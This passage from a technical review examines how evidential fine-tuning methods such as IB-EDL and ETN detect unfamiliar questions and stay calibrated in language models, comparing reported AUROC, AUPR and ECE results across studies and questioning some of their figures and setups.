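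A method can separate familiar from unfamiliar questions well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives every familiar question a confidence of 0.89 and every unfamiliar one 0.88, and gets 89% and 88% of them right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on both sets. It also separates them with an AUROC of 1, though a gap of one percentage point would hardly matter to a user. If the model reported 0.30 on the unfamiliar questions instead, the AUROC would still be 1, but its confidence on those questions would be 58 points too low.

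### Should confidence fall on questions a model answers well?

The two aims conflict in tests by Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA and used ARC-C, ARC-E and CommonsenseQA as unfamiliar sets. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model got 88.6% of OpenBookQA questions and 88.1% of ARC-E questions right. A calibrated model would therefore have nearly the same average confidence on both.

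When the researchers used the highest option probability to tell the two sets apart, ordinary fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.58 and IB-EDL had 0.88. An AUROC of 0.58 is poor for detection, but a model whose confidence reflected only its chance of being right would also score about 0.5 if the two sets contained a similar mix of easy and hard questions.

Lower confidence may be justified when the developer doesn't know how well the model will do. The same model correctly answered only 79.2% of ARC-C questions and 69.4% of CommonsenseQA questions, so its accuracy over the three unfamiliar sets, including ARC-E, averaged 78.9%. If it could recognise that a question was unfamiliar but not tell which set it came from, an average confidence of 0.79 would match its accuracy over the three sets together, but would still be nine points too low on ARC-E.

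Detecting ARC-E questions barely helps a system that declines to answer when uncertain. If the model answers 89 of 100 familiar questions and 88 of 100 ARC-E questions correctly, a perfect detector that rejects every ARC-E question raises the accuracy of the remaining answers from 88.5% to 89%, but discards 88 correct answers. If the model got only 30 of the 100 unfamiliar questions right, rejecting them would raise accuracy from 59.5% to 89%. The detection AUROC is 1 in both cases.

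### Detection after evidential fine-tuning

The table gives Llama3-8B's AUROCs for distinguishing OpenBookQA from each unfamiliar dataset. In each cell, the first number uses the highest option probability and the second uses the uncertainty mass, which only evidential methods provide.

| Method | ARC-C | ARC-E | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
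| Laplace-LoRA | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Plain EDL | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| I-EDL | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.74 |
| R-EDL | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
| IB-EDL | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.85 |

Every evidential method clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning here, and IB-EDL outperformed the other evidential methods shown. Li and colleagues reused the settings from their OpenBookQA calibration tests, so they didn't tune IB-EDL separately for detection. The results were less uniform with Llama2-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.72 to 0.76, while plain EDL scored only 0.68 on ARC-C by highest probability. IB-EDL still scored 0.86 to 0.87.

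IB-EDL's advantage nearly disappears when the unfamiliar questions are very different from OpenBookQA, such as the MMLU exam questions on abstract algebra and on high school and college mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning separated these from OpenBookQA with an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.936 for IB-EDL. R-EDL did worse than both, at 0.884. IB-EDL's large gains therefore come from the sets most similar to OpenBookQA, including one that the model answers about as well as OpenBookQA itself.

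Results for IB-EDL make it doubtful that uncertainty mass measures missing knowledge. If it did, IB-EDL should distinguish college mathematics questions from OpenBookQA much better than it distinguishes the easy science questions in ARC-E. Its AUROC by uncertainty mass was 0.936 for mathematics, compared with 0.948 for ARC-E with Llama3-8B and 0.885 with Llama2-7B. Li and colleagues name Llama2-7B in the text of the mathematics experiment but Llama3-8B in the table's caption, so it is unclear which ARC-E result is the right comparison. With either model, IB-EDL usually assigns more uncertainty mass to ARC-E questions than to OpenBookQA questions. This may reflect format or wording, which can differ between data sets even when the required knowledge is similar.

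### Why the ETN study ranks the methods differently

Chun and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with OpenBookQA as the familiar set and subsets of MMLU as the unfamiliar questions, and found no advantage for IB-EDL. The table gives these results.

| Method | AUPR, highest probability | AUROC, highest probability | AUPR, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning | 0.898 | 0.835 | – |
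| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.824 |
| Dirichlet Meta-Model | 0.851 | 0.790 | 0.816 |
| Plain EDL | 0.799 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| IB-EDL | 0.897 | 0.828 | 0.682 |
| ETN | 0.917 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The AUPR figures look better than they are because familiar questions are the positive class and outnumber the unfamiliar ones. Chun and colleagues don't state the chance level, but with OpenBookQA as the familiar set it appears to be about 0.61. ODIN, an older detection method, had an AUPR of 0.61 there, although its AUROC of 0.501 was no better than chance. The sizes of the public test sets give the same figure. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, and the MMLU subjects listed in the supplement have 412 on computer science, 145 on engineering and 470 on mathematics, so the familiar share is 0.55, 0.78 and 0.52 in the three comparisons, an average of 0.61. With RACE as the familiar set, ODIN's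 AUPR was 0.81 at an AUROC of 0.497, so an AUPR of 0.90 would be a much weaker result there than with OpenBookQA.

The same calculation adds to the doubts about the study's Laplace-LoRA baseline, which had a reported AUPR of 0.25. Even the worst possible ranking would average about 0.41 on these test sets, so the reported figure can't be right as described.

The unfamiliar questions, not the metric, help explain the conflict with Li and colleagues' results. IB-EDL was level with ordinary fine-tuning by AUROC too, and plain EDL was well behind. Chun and colleagues' mathematics subset covers the same three subjects as the one on which Li and colleagues found a gain of only two points. Ordinary confidence already separates such questions from familiar ones fairly well, which leaves less room for improvement than on ARC-E.

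Differences in training probably account for the rest. Li and colleagues trained each evidential model on the full OpenBookQA training set for 10,080 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. Chun and colleagues adapted an already fine-tuned model, making five passes over the smaller validation set at a learning rate 20 times as high, which lowered the accuracy of both methods. Chun and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the adaptation data for plain EDL and IB-EDL, but the one with the lowest loss for ETN. Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the training questions can favour one that has memorised them, which may have made the baselines' confidence worse.

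The two studies are therefore compatible. One suggests that full evidential training helps to distinguish similar data sets, and the other that brief evidential training of a finished model doesn't help with more distant ones. Neither study tested full evidential training on all the unfamiliar sets, which would show how much the training method and the similarity of the data sets each contribute to the results.

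ETN's advantage is also uncertain. With OpenBookQA as the familiar set, the main AUROC table lists 0.871 for ETN, but a second table in the same supplement lists 0.834 for what is described as the same test. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.835, so if the lower figure is right, ETN had no advantage on this test. With RACE as the familiar set, both tables list 0.876 for ETN, compared with 0.870 for ordinary fine-tuning.

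The supplement also shows that a method can detect unfamiliar inputs well even when it answers questions poorly. SNGP changes the output layer so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. After adaptation, it answered only 39.5% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Yet its detection AUPR was 0.947, compared with 0.917 for ETN, which answered 88.8% correctly. SNGP's results varied a lot between runs, so its lead over ETN may be chance.

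### Does the amount of evidence detect better than ordinary confidence?

If total concentration carries information that the probabilities lack, the benefit should be clearest on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues report results for five evidential methods, three language models and three unfamiliar datasets, which allows 45 comparisons between uncertainty mass and the highest option probability. Uncertainty mass had the higher AUROC in nine of them, five of which were for IB-EDL. That method's clearest gains were on ARC-E, where using uncertainty mass instead of the highest probability raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.95 with Llama3-8B and from 0.90 to 0.94 with Mistral-7B. On CommonsenseQA, its uncertainty mass did worse than its highest probability with all three models. For I-EDL and R-EDL, uncertainty mass was never the better score.

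Uncertainty mass can also perform much worse than highest probability. On the mathematics questions, VID, an older evidential method based on variational inference, had an AUROC of 0.916 using highest probability and 0.666 using uncertainty mass. IB-EDL's two AUROCs were nearly identical on these questions.

In the language-model tests by Chun and colleagues, mutual information never beat the highest probability on AUPR, except with the faulty Laplace-LoRA baseline. For ETN, the highest probability was the best of three scores with both language models and both familiar datasets. This weakens the case for ETN over scaling with a single learned multiplier, because ETN's largest advantage over that method was in mutual information, while a developer who wants to detect unfamiliar questions would do better to use ETN's highest probability.

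Comparing scores within one method doesn't settle whether evidential training helps, because the training also changes the probabilities. IB-EDL's highest probability detected the similar data sets far better than an ordinary model's did. Most of IB-EDL's benefit is therefore available from the highest probability alone, and uncertainty mass adds to it in some cases.

### Distilled students report the wrong kind of uncertainty

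Nemani and colleagues tested whether students distilled from a prompt ensemble could detect unfamiliar text. They trained the students only on Amazon reviews, then compared uncertainty on those reviews with uncertainty on SST2, YouTube comments and Yahoo questions. The Dirichlet student and the teacher ensemble provide both epistemic and aleatoric scores, while the softmax student provides only total entropy. The table gives AUROCs.

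| Unfamiliar set | Teacher, epistemic | Teacher, aleatoric | Dirichlet student, epistemic | Dirichlet student, aleatoric | Softmax student, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| YouTube | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Yahoo | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Epistemic uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs, and for the teacher it was the better of the two scores on every set. The Dirichlet student showed the opposite pattern. On YouTube comments, its aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.57 nats and its epistemic uncertainty only 0.03, compared with 0.17 and 0.08 for the teacher. The student was more uncertain overall, but almost all of its uncertainty was aleatoric, meaning it was attributed to the data.

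The entropy formulas make this likely because they count most of the uncertainty as aleatoric even when there is no evidence. With two options and parameters of at least 1, the epistemic score is at most 0.19 nats, its value for Dir(1, 1), and it shrinks as the total concentration rises. A system that asked the user to rephrase when aleatoric uncertainty was high, and consulted another source when epistemic uncertainty was high, would usually choose the wrong action for this student.

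The Yahoo result is hard to interpret because Yahoo and Amazon have different numbers of classes. Amazon reviews have two, so their entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, while Yahoo questions have ten, which allows up to 2.30. The Dirichlet student's total entropy averaged 2.16 on Yahoo. Any Yahoo question with an entropy above 0.69 ranks as more uncertain than every Amazon review, even if the student is fairly sure of the question's topic.

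Dividing each entropy by its maximum would remove this advantage, but not all of the difference. The average on Yahoo would be 0.94, compared with roughly 0.14 on Amazon, judging by the distances that Nemani and colleagues report between the two distributions. The remaining gap may come from the labels rather than the text. The student was trained only to choose between two sentiment labels, so nothing in its training raised the evidence for ten topics. If the ten logits lie between −2 and 2, the range that Li and colleagues call typical, the softplus formula limits confidence to 0.24. The student would then look very uncertain even about the topic of an Amazon review. Testing it on Amazon reviews with the same ten topics would separate the effect of the labels from that of the unfamiliar text.

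SST2 is a cleaner test because it has the same two sentiment labels as Amazon. But as with ARC-E, it is not obvious that a good model should be less sure about the new inputs, which here are film reviews. When the researchers set up a teacher for each dataset, the prompt ensemble was 95.5% accurate on SST2 and 95.9% on Amazon. The student was still more uncertain about the film reviews. Its teacher's predictions disagreed no more on them than on Amazon reviews, so the student can't have inherited the difference from the teacher. Nemani and colleagues suggest early stopping or the structure of the Dirichlet output as explanations, as they did for the student's improved calibration.

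### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Li and colleagues also measured whether models trained on OpenBookQA stayed calibrated elsewhere. The table gives ECE for Llama3-8B, in percent.

| Method | OpenBookQA (familiar) | ARC-C | ARC-E | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy fine-tuning | 10.5 | 18.0 | 9.6 | 27.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.3 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Plain EDL | 8.3 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
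| I-EDL | 7.6 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 6.0 |
| R-EDL | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 12.8 |
| IB-EDL | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The ordinary model's ECE changed mostly because its accuracy did. Assuming it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was 99% on OpenBookQA and 97–98% on the other three sets, while its accuracy ranged from 69% to 89%. Because its average confidence was near 100% on every set, its ECE was close to its error rate.

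ARC-C is barely unfamiliar to a model trained on OpenBookQA. That model had an accuracy of 79.2% and an ECE of 18.0% on ARC-C, while ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-C itself gave 79.7% and 19.7%. CommonsenseQA is a larger shift, since training on it raised accuracy from 69.4% to 81.5%. Results on CommonsenseQA are therefore stronger evidence than results on ARC-C about whether calibration generalizes to unfamiliar data.

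A method can be well calibrated on an unfamiliar dataset and still be poor at detecting that it is unfamiliar. On ARC-E, Laplace-LoRA had the worst detection AUROC in the table above, 0.56, but the lowest ECE, 3.0%. Plain EDL detected ARC-E much better but had an ECE of 10.1%. Its confidence tended to be lower on ARC-E than on OpenBookQA, while its accuracy was only slightly lower, so most of its calibration error was probably underconfidence. Lower confidence helped on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell sharply and plain EDL's ECE was less than a third of the ordinary model's. A method that lowers confidence on anything unusual will look well calibrated only when accuracy also falls.

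IB-EDL did well on all three sets, with the lowest ECE on ARC-C and CommonsenseQA. However, Li and colleagues adjusted it separately for each set, which they didn't do in their main experiments. They subtracted ζσₖ from each Dirichlet parameter, a correction described in their appendix, and set ζ to −1 for ARC-C, 3 for ARC-E and −5 for CommonsenseQA.

The IB-EDL paper recommends choosing ζ from a calibration curve on training or validation data. But one model and one familiar validation set would give one best value, so the three different values must rely on information about the unfamiliar sets. In practice, a developer wouldn't have labelled examples of inputs nobody had anticipated. The comparison favours IB-EDL because Laplace-LoRA, plain EDL and the other baselines had no equivalent adjustment. Without results at ζ = 0, it is impossible to tell how much of IB-EDL's calibration under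 shift came from training rather than from adjusting ζ.

The adjustment can also raise confidence in an answer when it is meant to lower it, because more Dirichlet uncertainty doesn't always mean less confidence. Li and colleagues recommend a positive ζ for an overconfident model, to increase its uncertainty. If the parameters are 7, 2, 2 and 2, and every option has the same spread, subtracting 1 from each gives 6, 1, 1 and 1. The uncertainty mass rises from 0.31 to 0.44, as intended, but confidence in the first answer also rises, from 0.54 to 0.67. Adding 1 to each would lower that confidence to 0.47. This may explain why the largest negative value was used for CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was lowest and a model would most need to reduce its confidence.

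The better methods differ less in NLL. On ARC-C, IB-EDL had an NLL of 0.72, while Laplace-LoRA, I-EDL and R-EDL all had 0.73. On CommonsenseQA, IB-EDL's 0.93 was close to I-EDL's 0.94 but well below Laplace-LoRA's 1.15. On ARC-E, Laplace-LoRA was slightly better than IB-EDL, at 0.42 to 0.44. The evidential methods seem to degrade less than Laplace-LoRA when accuracy falls a lot, but a single data set is weak evidence for that.

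### Free text, larger models and unknown facts

The language models in these detection studies have 7 to 9 billion parameters and choose from a fixed list of options or classes. Li and colleagues leave free-text answers to future work, partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure uncertainty in them. An evidential classifier also needs a fixed set of options to define its Dirichlet distribution, which free-text questions don't provide.

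Goloburda and colleagues tested a wider range of models on free text, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, though none of their 16 uncertainty scores is evidential. Unlike the questions in ARC-E, their questions with missing context can't be answered no matter how much a model knows. The researchers removed key details from ordinary questions, had people check that the edited questions needed clarification, and counted only a request for clarification as correct. The models almost never asked for clarification and usually picked an interpretation to answer. Their uncertainty scores tended to be lower on these questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong.

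Token probabilities and agreement among samples fail here much as they do on consistent errors, because a model that always gives the same interpretation appears confident in it. An evidential score that tracks how strongly the model favours one option could fail the same way. The detection tests above don't reveal this problem, because their unfamiliar questions still have a correct option.

The results also varied greatly between models. On ordinary questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 1 is ideal. Stated confidence was the best of the 16 scores for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-14B when the test mixed ordinary questions with questions that lacked context, but it did very badly for Llama-3.3-70B on questions with several right answers. Findings from a few small models are therefore a weak guide to how an evidential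 method would behave on a larger one.

Whether a data set was used for fine-tuning is also a poor guide to what a model knows. ARC-E counts as unfamiliar because the researchers didn't fine-tune the model on it, although the model answers it well, and OpenBookQA counts as familiar even where the model gets a question wrong. The eyewitness questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote come closer to testing facts a model can't know. They have four options, so an evidential classifier could answer them without any change to its output. If its uncertainty mass measures missing knowledge, it should be high on these questions and low on the ARC-E questions that the model answers correctly, even though neither set was used for fine-tuning.
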